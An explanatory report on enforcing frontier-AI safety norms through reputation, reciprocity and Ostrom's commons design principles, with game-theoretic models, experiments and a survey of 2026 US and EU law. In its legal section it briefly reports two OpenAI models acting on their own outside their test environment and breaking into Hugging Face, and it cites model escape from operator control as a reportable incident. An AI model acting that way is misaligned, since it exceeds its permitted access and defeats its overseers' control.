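# Reputation and reciprocity as enforcement of AI safety norms without a central regulator

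## Safety norms and the absence of a single enforcer

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how to develop or release artificial intelligence safely, whether or not it is written down or legally binding. Some of these norms now have legal force in some places, but no authority can make every leading AI company and every government follow the same ones. Without a common authority, people can still hold each other to rules informally, by remembering who kept them and treating one another accordingly. Whether this can work for AI depends first on who the actors are and what they would have to give up to follow the norms.

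### The actors and three of their norms

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) treats this small number as an advantage for anyone trying to govern the field. A state can follow a handful of firms without a large new bureaucracy, and the leaders' practices tend to become the benchmark for other companies.

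Makers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then run or alter the model. Ball points out that malicious users can strip out the safeguards, often with very little computing power. Open-weight developers therefore have to take any precautions before they publish the weights.

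The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and each government wants its own country's developers to do well. The European Union has fewer, but most leading developers want to sell in its market. Some American states, most notably California and New York, have passed laws of their own. A company's reputation depends on what customers, investors, employees, journalists and outside testers think of it.

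Developers and legislators have converged on several safety norms, three of which are concrete enough to serve as examples throughout this report. One is to test a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Companies describe these tests in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Testing takes staff and computing power, and it delays a product that a rival may release first. Finding a dangerous capability is a greater burden than the test itself, because the company then has to fix the model or shelve it.

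Another norm is to secure the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. A company has its own reasons to protect a valuable asset, but those reasons probably lead to too little security. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs more than keeping out a commercial rival, and strict security slows the company's own researchers, who work with the weights every day. Much of the harm from a stolen model would also fall on people who never did business with the company.

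The last of the three norms is to report incidents, such as a model escaping its operators' control. A company that reports an incident is embarrassed and may be sued, while its competitors learn from the mistake without either consequence. A company that keeps quiet may also never be found out.

These norms predate the laws that now include them. The preamble to New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, states that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some were not disclosing enough, or not doing so consistently.

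### Why a company breaks a norm it agrees with

A developer may want everyone to keep a safety norm and still do better by breaking it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain this using the concept of a public good, a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A stable climate is one of their examples. Ocean fish are not a public good, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is like a stable climate in that everyone benefits from it, including companies that did nothing to bring it about. But a company that takes precautions pays for them itself. An actor that enjoys the benefit without paying its share of the cost is called a free rider.

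In an example with invented numbers, two companies can each act cautiously to lower the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Each company's caution is worth 3 to itself and 3 to the other, but the cautious company loses 4 in delay, staff and computing power. If both are cautious, each gains 6 and loses 4, for a net gain of 2.

| | Company B is cautious | Company B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
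| **Company A is cautious** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **Company A cuts corners** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 by cutting corners and 2 by being cautious. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by doing the same and −1 by being cautious. Either way A gains 1 by cutting corners, and B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and get 0 when they could have got 2 by both being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *b* is the benefit to each company from one company's caution, and *c* is what a company gives up by being cautious, the dilemma arises whenever *b* < *c* < 2*b*. Each company then loses by its own caution, but both gain if both are cautious.

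Nobody has measured *b* and *c* for real developers, and the table could be wrong in either direction. If a company has so much to lose from a disaster that *b* exceeds *c*, it will be cautious whatever its rival does. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility for great powers, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to supply a public good regardless of what others contribute. They also note that some safety work makes models more capable, so the company that pays for it would get a private return.

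Competition, however, increases the incentive to cut corners. If customers leave a cautious company for a faster one, and this shifts 2 units of payoff from the first to the second, a company that cuts corners against a cautious rival now receives 5, while the rival's payoff falls to −3. The gain from cutting corners rises from 1 to 3, whatever the other company does.

Caution becomes the better choice when cutting corners brings any penalty larger than the gain from it, which is 1, or 3 in the competitive version. The obvious source of such a penalty is a regulator with the power to fine.

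### What the law binds in December 2026

Regulators with that power exist, but each covers only part of the field. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office may demand technical documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU if they supply its market. Makers of the most advanced models must deal with risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*), while separate rules for AI in high-risk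 uses will not apply until December 2027 and August 2028.

Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had a staff of 36. That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

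The United States has no federal counterpart, but California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework with capability thresholds and report on each new model. It also forbids them to lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own framework. Developers must report a critical incident to the state within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

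New York's RAISE Act resembles it but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. As of December 2026, its safety duties do not yet bind anyone. The state has opened a registration portal, and in November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

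The patchwork of state AI laws could grow or shrink. A proposed sequel to the New York law would require independent audits and might limit developers' computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would instead override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

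"No central regulator" means that, although plenty of law exists, none of it covers every developer and every state. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. China has its own rules for AI services offered to its public, but they do not bind a San Francisco laboratory that offers none there. Even less law exists between governments, and the United States and China have so far only talked. The accord that leading developers signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

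Even where New York's law applies, its enforcement is limited. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, which makes the framework a legal duty. But the company writes that framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days. The list of reportable incidents is also narrow. Theft of model weights does not by itself count as a "critical safety incident" unless it results in death or bodily injury. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company just over that threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. A developer that could get months ahead of its rivals by cutting corners might well decide the penalty is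 worth paying.

Some writers would not want a single enforcer even if governments could agree on one. Ball argues that a centralized government regulator would adapt too slowly to the technology, and prefers competing private bodies that government authorizes and developers choose to join. Under that system too, much depends on companies' incentives to join and then follow the rules.

### Reputation, reciprocity and prestige

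An actor's reputation is what others believe about its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. For example, a landlord checks an applicant's reputation by calling their previous landlord.

Direct reciprocity means treating another as it has treated you. Two parents take turns minding each other's children, for example, and one stops when the other keeps making excuses. This requires only that each remembers what the other did. Indirect reciprocity means treating another according to how it has treated third parties. You lend your ladder to a neighbour who has never done anything for you because you have seen him clear snow from an elderly woman's steps. Indirect reciprocity therefore depends on people seeing or hearing about how others behave. Between developers, direct reciprocity might consist of passing a warning about a hacking campaign to a rival that once did the same. Refusing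 to work with a rival because it hid an incident from its customers would be indirect reciprocity.

Prestige is status that people freely give to someone whose skill or success they admire. Young cooks put up with long hours and poor pay in a celebrated chef's kitchen because they want to learn from her. Dominance rests on force, as when people give way to a bully because of what he might do to them. A company with a reputation for careful work could attract researchers much as the chef attracts cooks, provided researchers admire care at least as much as powerful models.

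People often say that reputation will keep companies honest, but they use the word for three different things: information, punishment and reward. A landlord who calls to check on a rental applicant gets information. Turning the applicant down is a punishment, and waiving the deposit for a good tenant is a reward. Any of these can fail while the others work.

Under New York's RAISE Act, developers send incident reports to a state office, but a customer choosing between two developers will not learn from that office which one had an accident. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office's annual report, which begins in 2028, will give only anonymized and aggregated figures.

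Punishing a careless developer can burden the punisher. A business that drops the developer may be giving up the best model on the market, and it has little reason to go first if it expects other customers to stay. This burden is heavy when most actors break the norm, but almost disappears when the threat of punishment deters everyone, because nobody has to carry it out. Rewards become more burdensome as compliance rises, since they must be given every time somebody behaves well. Both rewards and punishments can go to the wrong developers if the information behind them is wrong, since a developer that reports its accidents candidly can look worse than one that hides them.

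In the table, cutting corners was worth 1 to a company, or 3 when customers were ready to switch. The question is whether others who learn of a developer's conduct can respond in ways that make it lose more than it gains from cutting corners, and do so reliably enough that its rivals are willing to be cautious too.

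## When a reputation makes keeping a promise worthwhile

In the example with two companies, each chose once between caution and cutting corners. Real developers face that choice with every new model, in front of much the same customers, investors and rivals, so a breach today can lose them business for years. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before.

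### How likely detection must be, and how large the loss

Suppose a company has promised to test each model for dangerous capabilities and is thinking of secretly skipping the tests. Let *g* be what it gains by skipping them for one period, say a year, and let *p* be the probability that others find out. If they do, the company loses *L* in every later period, as customers leave and researchers take jobs elsewhere.

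Later losses count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much the company values the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 5 next year weighs as much as a loss of 4.5 now, and the same loss a year later weighs 4.05. Over all later years the losses add up to

δ*L* + δ²*L* + δ³*L* + … = δ*L*/(1 − δ).

The company suffers them only with probability *p*, so keeping the promise pays when

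*g* ≤ *p*δ*L*/(1 − δ).

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the condition for the case where everyone sees everything and *p* is 1. The result is the same if the company plans to skip the tests every year until somebody notices, because if it should expect to lose more than it gains by skipping them one year, the same is true the next year.

With a gain of 10, the condition works out as follows.

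| Discount factor δ | Loss per period *L* | Total loss after exposure | Lowest *p* that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 45 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | none |

In the last row the total loss is smaller than the gain, so the company would skip the tests even if exposure were certain.

These numbers are invented, but each variable corresponds to something real. For an AI company, *g* is largest when a rival is about to release a similar model or when tests seem likely to reveal a problem that is expensive to fix. The detection rate *p* differs greatly from norm to norm. If a developer doesn't publish the report that California requires for a new model, others can notice immediately, but weak security around model weights may be discovered only after a theft, and perhaps not even then. *L* depends on what others would withdraw, and a customer that cares only about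 price and performance would withdraw nothing.

The discount factor δ reflects patience, but Wolitzky notes that it can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another period. This matters if a company believes it will soon be so far ahead that no customer, rival or government could realistically refuse it, because it then expects its reputation to stop mattering. The company in the second row has a δ of 0.9 from impatience alone. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the game ends this way, its effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 0.22 to 0.78. At a 30% chance, no detection rate is high enough. Expecting a decisive lead probably raises *g* as well, since a few months saved might decide who gets the lead. A company that expects to go bankrupt has just as little reason to protect its reputation.

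Cooperation breaks down if everybody knows exactly which round will be the last. Nobody has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so everybody cheats. Good behaviour in the round before it then can't earn good treatment later, so everybody cheats in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about which round is last prevents this, provided the end seems distant enough.

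Partners can increase a violator's loss by linking one norm to another. Suppose δ is 0.8, every breach is detected, and a developer has two arrangements with its rivals, one for sharing security warnings and one for testing each other's models. Each is worth 1 per period, so a developer that loses one loses 4 in total. Cheating on the warnings would gain it 2, and cheating on the tests would gain it 5. If the rivals treat the arrangements separately, the developer honours the first and cheats on the second. If any breach ends both, the developer honours both, because even cheating on both at once would gain it only 7 and lose it 8. Wolitzky traces this idea to work by Bernheim and Whinston on firms that compete in several markets. Linking works only when the loss from ending one of the arrangements exceeds the gain from cheating on it.

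### Punishment by those who were not cheated

If only the people a company had harmed reacted, *L* would often be close to zero, because skipping a safety test may harm nobody, or only people who don't know they were harmed. Economists call it community enforcement when people other than the victim punish the offender. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested people can sustain it even if each of them knows only what they have personally experienced.

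Traders who meet in random pairs and cannot recognize one another can still keep each other honest if they are patient enough. Each deals honestly until a partner cheats, and from then on cheats everyone. Cheating therefore spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to whoever started it, and this prospect deters traders from cheating in the first place. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that these "contagious" punishments can survive small amounts of error, so a single mistake need not ruin the community.

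Among AI developers, contagion would be a poor way to enforce safety. If one company skipped tests, the others would skip theirs, and the punishment would fall on the public. Kandori also studied communities where everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes systematically after a breach. Such a community can punish the violator specifically and sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. There are few frontier developers, which should help. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe exclusion as a powerful threat in small groups whose members can accurately observe one another.

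A threat deters nobody if the punishers would rather not carry it out. In the simplest version of contagion, a trader whose first partner cheats may prefer to stay honest for a while, because that slows the spread of cheating through a group he still has to trade with. Ellison softened the punishment until it only just deterred the first act of cheating. Once cheating has begun to spread, honesty brings a trader less, so joining in becomes the better choice. The problem is harder with customers, because somebody who gets a shoddy product from one seller still has good reason to buy from the next, who is probably honest. A threat to stop buying from everyone is therefore hard to believe.

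A violator can also pay others not to punish it. In a model of informal loans by Karlan and colleagues, which Wolitzky describes, a borrower who defaults can pay a mutual friend enough to make up for falling out with the lender. The risk of losing that friend therefore deters default only to the extent that the friend values the lender. Survey data from two shantytowns in Lima supported some of the model's subtler predictions. An AI company that broke a safety promise could similarly offer a large customer a discount.

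Someone also has to report the breach. In 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers on eBay still rated each other, sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings. Developers that assess one another's models could face similar retaliation.

Harsh punishment can discourage reporting too. Wolitzky cites work by Ali and Miller in which people have reason to tell the truth about one another's records if ostracism is temporary, but not if it is permanent. But a shorter punishment requires better detection. With *g* at 10, *L* at 5 and δ at 0.9, ending the loss after five years raises the necessary detection rate from 0.22 to 0.54, and ending it after three years raises the rate to 0.82.

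### Telling a justified refusal from a selfish one

The simplest way to punish a violator is to stop helping it. But to an outsider, a company that refuses to help a violator can look just like one that refuses to help anyone. Most research on indirect reciprocity is about how observers can tell the two apart.

Biologists study this with a game in which players meet in random pairs. One player, the donor, can give up *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. (The whole benefit goes to the recipient, whereas in the earlier table a cautious company also benefited from its own caution.) The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, proposed that players nonetheless help those who have helped others. Under their rule, image scoring, a player's score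 goes up for helping and down for refusing.

Helping takes *c* from the donor and gives the recipient *b*. A donor who refuses keeps *c*, but the next donor knows about the refusal with probability *q* and then withholds *b*. A donor who does not know helps anyway. Refusing therefore loses *qb* on average, so helping is worthwhile when *q* > *c*/*b*. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 6, donors must know their partners' records more than a third of the time. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, found the same threshold when the observers who award reputations are as poorly informed as the donors.

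Image scoring nevertheless has a flaw, which an example with three companies shows. Company B has hidden an incident from its customers, and both A and C know it. B asks A for a new method of testing models. If A shared it, A would lose 2 and B would gain 6. A declines. C then has to decide whether to share some of its own safety research, which is worth 6 to A.

| Rule C uses to judge A | A's payoff if it refuses B | A's payoff if it helps B |
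|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 4 |
| Standing | 6 | 4 |
| Stern judging | 6 | −2 |

Under image scoring, C considers only that A refused to help, and so refuses to help A. A would have done better to help the violator. Nakamura and Masuda explain that players who help everybody can therefore displace those who discriminate, and once nobody discriminates, cheating goes unpunished. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity when players sometimes make mistakes, but a rule called standing can.

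Under the standing rule, a refusal damages a company's reputation only if the company it refused was in good standing. C therefore considers B's record and still shares its research with A. Under stern judging, C would also lower A's reputation for helping B. Under either rule, punishing the violator is now the more profitable choice for A. However, C needs to know that A refused, whom it refused, and what that company had done.

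Standing and stern judging both belong to the "leading eight", the rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found in a systematic search for ones that keep cooperation stable despite errors. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what the eight have in common. Players in good standing help each other and keep their good standing by doing so. A player who refuses to help someone in good standing loses their own, but refusing to help a violator does not affect it. A violator can regain good standing by helping someone who has it. The rules differ on whether helping a violator is acceptable and on how two violators should treat each other.

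If errors are very rare, all eight are stable whenever *b* exceeds *c*. For the basic version of standing and for stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues also derived what happens when errors are common:

*b*/*c* > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)].

Here μ is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, *e* the chance that a player means to help and fails, and *d* the chance that a refusal passes for help. If each is 0.1, the benefit must be at least about 1.5 times the cost. If *d* rises to 0.5, the benefit must be at least about 2.8 times the cost. When μ reaches 0.5, reputations are no more accurate than coin tosses, and no benefit is large enough. These results also assume that all observers share one opinion of each player. They can fail when observers judge separately and disagree, which is one way secrecy weakens reputation.

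Some punishments require more than refusing to cooperate, such as paying for an investigation of a rival's claims. An actor that keeps the rule but leaves such costs to others is a second-order free rider. In the model of Glynatsi and colleagues, punishing is better for the punisher than refusing only if it improves the punisher's reputation enough to outweigh the cost. If good standing is worth 6 and punishing costs 1, then punishing has to raise the chance of being in good standing by more than about 17 percentage points.

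Wolitzky describes a way for reputation to work with less information. Suppose a company can walk away from a partner, leaving both worse off than if they had cooperated. Nobody gains by walking away from an honest partner, so observers who see a company leave have no reason to suspect selfishness and don't need to know the partner's history. A customer that cancels a useful contract therefore sends a clearer signal than a rival that withholds its research, because a selfish rival would withhold it too.

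Better information about some acts can make it more tempting to cheat on others. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, compared honest players with hypocrites, who help only in public. Let *s* be the share of acts that are public and *p* the chance that somebody notices a private one. A player who cheats in private saves *c*. With probability *p* it loses its good name, and it then goes without *b* until somebody sees it behave well, which takes 1/[*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*] rounds on average. Private honesty is stable only if

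*pb* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*] > *c*.

If *p* is 0.1 and half of all acts are public, *b* must be more than 5.5 times *c*. The threshold rises to 9.1 times *c* if nine in ten acts are public, because a player with many chances to behave well in public can quickly repair its reputation. A developer found to have neglected its security could recover in the same way by publishing a lot about its testing. Of the 256 rules for assigning reputations that Ohtsuki and colleagues examined, 48 can make hypocrisy stable and only 9 can make full honesty stable.

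### What people do in experiments

People respond when others might hear about their behavior. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had 265 people play four rounds of an online public-goods game, in which each player decided how many points to give to the group. Some could send notes about other members to those members' future partners. Some could fine other members, giving up one point for every three they took away. A third set could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

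Participants gave an average of 7.4 points a round where gossip was possible and 6.4 where it was not, a difference on the border of statistical significance. The effect on earnings was clearer: participants earned 64 points in total with gossip and 56 without. Fines made no significant overall difference to giving, although they seemed to help in the last two rounds, and they reduced earnings from 65 to 55. In a later game without gossip or fines, people who had started out with gossip entrusted more points to a stranger (7.9 against 6.4) and returned a larger share of what strangers entrusted to them (40% against 32%). Giving was lowest in the final round, at 6.6 points, but it did not collapse, as it would have if players were perfectly calculating and knew the game was ending. The comparison favours gossip, but gossip was free in this experiment, whereas anyone who criticizes a powerful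 business partner usually loses something by it.

Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities who already knew one another. Participants looked at photographs of their neighbours and marked those they considered especially generous or selfish. They also gave coins to some neighbours, took coins from others, and could spend 1,000 pesos to reduce someone's payout by 4,000. Neighbours with a reputation for generosity received more gifts, and those with a reputation for selfishness received more punishment, even after the researchers accounted for each participant's own opinion of the neighbour.

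Those decisions were confidential, so nobody could improve their reputation by punishing. Some people evidently punish without the reward the theory requires, but few participants did so often. Participants punished 1% to 3% of the neighbours they could have punished, though each had money for at most fifteen punishments. They took coins from 41% to 59% of neighbours.

Standing requires people to distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones, and it is less certain that they do. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100. Donors who had refused a generous recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who had refused a stingy one. Yet participants were more willing to donate to those who had refused a generous recipient, a result the researchers could not clearly explain. In an earlier experiment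 by Milinski and colleagues, participants treated a donor who had refused someone the same way whether or not they could see whom the donor had refused. In another, by Ule and colleagues, conditional helpers who considered only what a person had done outnumbered those who also considered whom it was done to by about two to one. A company that stops working with a violator would therefore be wise to explain its reasons publicly, and should not count on being admired for its decision.

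### Partners who can say no

All of these models assume that the parties have many rounds ahead of them, that others can see or hear about what they do, and that everyone agrees on what counts as a violation. People can easily agree on that when the act is giving points or keeping them, but two well-informed engineers could disagree about whether a company tested an AI model thoroughly enough, especially when each company writes its own safety framework.

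The models also assume that others can refuse to deal with a violator. If customers will not give up the best model on the market, *L* stays small even with perfect information. Reputation is also weaker when a violator can always find new partners who know nothing of its past, because it loses little when the old ones leave.

One remedy, found in models Wolitzky describes, is for new partners to withhold full cooperation during a trial period, so that a serial cheat has to repeat the trial with each new partner. If the parties expect long careers, the trial has to last about as long as honest cooperation would take to earn what a single act of cheating would gain. If cheating once would gain as much as three years of cooperation, for example, the trial should last about three years. Developers could exchange routine security warnings during the trial and give each other access to unreleased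 models only afterward.

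## Ostrom's design principles applied to AI developers

Game theorists usually assume that everyone knows what counts as cheating and that the only problem is to make it unprofitable. Real groups also have to write the rules, find someone to monitor their members, and decide how to handle excuses. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how farmers, herders and fishers do this, and received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her work.

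### Beyond the state and private property

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, which are hard to fence off and which people deplete by using. Each user gains from taking a little more while everybody shares the loss, so users face much the same dilemma as two AI companies deciding whether to cut corners on safety. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that this leads to ruin, and many scholars came to believe that either a government should control the resource or it should be divided into private property.

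In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) objected that both camps had taken a metaphor too literally. The prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation because they are in jail and the district attorney sets the terms, whereas herders who share a meadow can talk to each other and make rules.

Ostrom used a small example to show how much government control depends on good information. Two herders each earn 10 if both graze moderately and 0 if both overgraze. A herder who overgrazes alone earns 11 and leaves the other with −1. If a government fines every overgrazer 2 and never makes a mistake, overgrazing alone brings only 9, and both herders graze moderately.

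If the government is right only 70% of the time, it fines 70% of overgrazers and 30% of moderate herders. When the neighbour grazes moderately, doing the same is worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, and overgrazing is worth 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6. Overgrazing is also better when the neighbour overgrazes, so both herders overgraze and each ends up with −1.4 after fines, which is worse than having no government. With a fine of 2, the government must be right more than 75% of the time to make moderate grazing the better choice. Doubling the fine lowers that threshold to 62.5%, but at the threshold, moderate herders would then lose an average of 1.5 each to mistaken fines, up from 0.5. A regulator that struggles to tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one could have the same problem.

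Private property has its own difficulties. If rain falls on one half of the meadow this year and on the other half next year, dividing it leaves each herder short of grass in some years. Fences also cost money, and they can't divide a fishery. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is even harder to divide among owners.

Ostrom recognized that self-government sometimes fails. *Governing the Commons* has a chapter on failures, and in *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) she again acknowledged that some communities do nothing to stop the overuse of their forests and fisheries. She wanted to know what the successful communities had in common.

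### The irrigation court in Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals near Valencia, Spain, met in a monastery to approve written rules on who could use the water, who had to maintain the canals and what fines offenders would pay. When Ostrom wrote, eight canals carried water from the River Turia to 16,000 hectares of farmland, and most farms were smaller than one hectare. Rain is scarce there, and in a dry season a farmer who takes water out of turn might save an entire crop.

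When water is low, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn has come opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. The next farmer is usually nearby, impatient for him to finish, and he will notice if the next farmer starts early. Each can therefore catch the other cheating with little extra effort. Paid guards called ditch-riders also patrol the canals. They work for a syndic, an official elected by the farmers on each canal, who must farm land there himself.

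On Thursday mornings, the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral. Lawyers take no part. One syndic questions the farmers involved in each case in front of a crowd. The court then decides on the spot under the rules of the farmers' canal, and the syndic from that canal doesn't vote.

Detailed records of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby irrigation community with a similar structure. It recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimated that roughly 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 chances in total. The records show some 200 thefts a year, which is 0.8% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3%. Two-thirds of the offenders appear in the records just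 once in a year.

Offenders paid fines of a few pennies at most, though the rules allowed much larger sums. The amount depended on how serious the offence was, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser got the rest.

The fines were only a few pennies, far less than a crop was worth, so they alone do not explain why so few farmers stole. Ostrom's explanation is that each farmer will keep the rules as long as most of the others do, because nobody wants to be the only one who waits his turn. When guards catch an offender, he learns that they would probably catch his neighbours too. A farmer who watches his neighbours learns whether it still makes sense to keep the rules himself. Because he benefits from watching, he is less tempted to leave it to others.

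Offenders' reputations also suffered when others heard what they had done. But Ostrom concluded that reputation and shared norms could not sustain cooperation by themselves in the long run, because every long-lived community she studied also spent time or money on monitoring and penalties. This is an inference from what the communities did, and a village could in principle have paid for guards it didn't need. Still, villages in Switzerland and Japan kept up their monitoring for centuries.

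### The eight principles and their record

The successful communities had different particular rules. In Murcia, south of Valencia, each farmer has a fixed time slot for taking water, while Alicante, which has a dam, auctions some of its water on Sunday mornings. Ostrom summed up the communities' more general similarities in eight design principles, which she called "still quite speculative".

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked Ostrom's principles against 91 later studies, which averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The reviewers also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. The table gives the number of successes for each principle, two or three of which have separate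 parts.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| What members get is in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help to change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
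| 4. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users have a quick, cheap, local way to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
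| 8. In larger systems, small groups manage their own affairs within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Accountable monitors have the best record, narrowly ahead of benefits proportional to contributions. Graduated sanctions, or penalties that increase in steps, have a more modest record. Only the result for nested groups is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

These are correlations, and each row covers a different set of cases, because many studies didn't mention every principle. Sometimes the cause runs the other way. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Communities also have to apply the principles they write into their rules. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the one that applied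 them strictly managed its forest well.

Some critics think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping pastures as they go and would gain little from fixed boundaries. In a district of western Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to manage their water by consensus and made little use of penalties. But much of the criticism that Cox and colleagues found was theoretical. The nine studies without substantial field evidence averaged only 2.33 on the five-point scale.

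### Eight questions for frontier developers

Two recent papers apply Ostrom's principles to AI. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies them to companies in which AI systems make decisions, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to AI resources that communities share, such as collections of training data. Neither paper is about safety rules among frontier developers, so extending the principles to those rules is an argument by analogy, and the last column below is a rough judgement.

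| Question | Frontier developers in December 2026 | Principle met? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside the boundary? | The leading companies are easy to list, but anyone can alter an open-weight model | Partly |
| Do the rules fit, and do costs match benefits? | Each company fits its safety framework to its own models, but pays for precautions that benefit everyone | Partly |
| Who writes the rules? | Each company writes its own framework, and some legislatures add duties | Partly |
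| Do monitors answer to the group? | Much of the checking is done by employees, who answer to their own company | Poorly |
| Do penalties rise by steps? | New York's maximum fine will have two steps, but customers and rivals have no agreed scale | Poorly |
| Who settles disputes? | Regulators and ordinary courts, usually slowly | Poorly |
| Do governments let the group organise? | Mostly, although antitrust law limits what rivals may agree | Mostly |
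| Are the layers nested? | Company frameworks sit beneath state and EU law, but no binding layer joins the United States and China | Partly |

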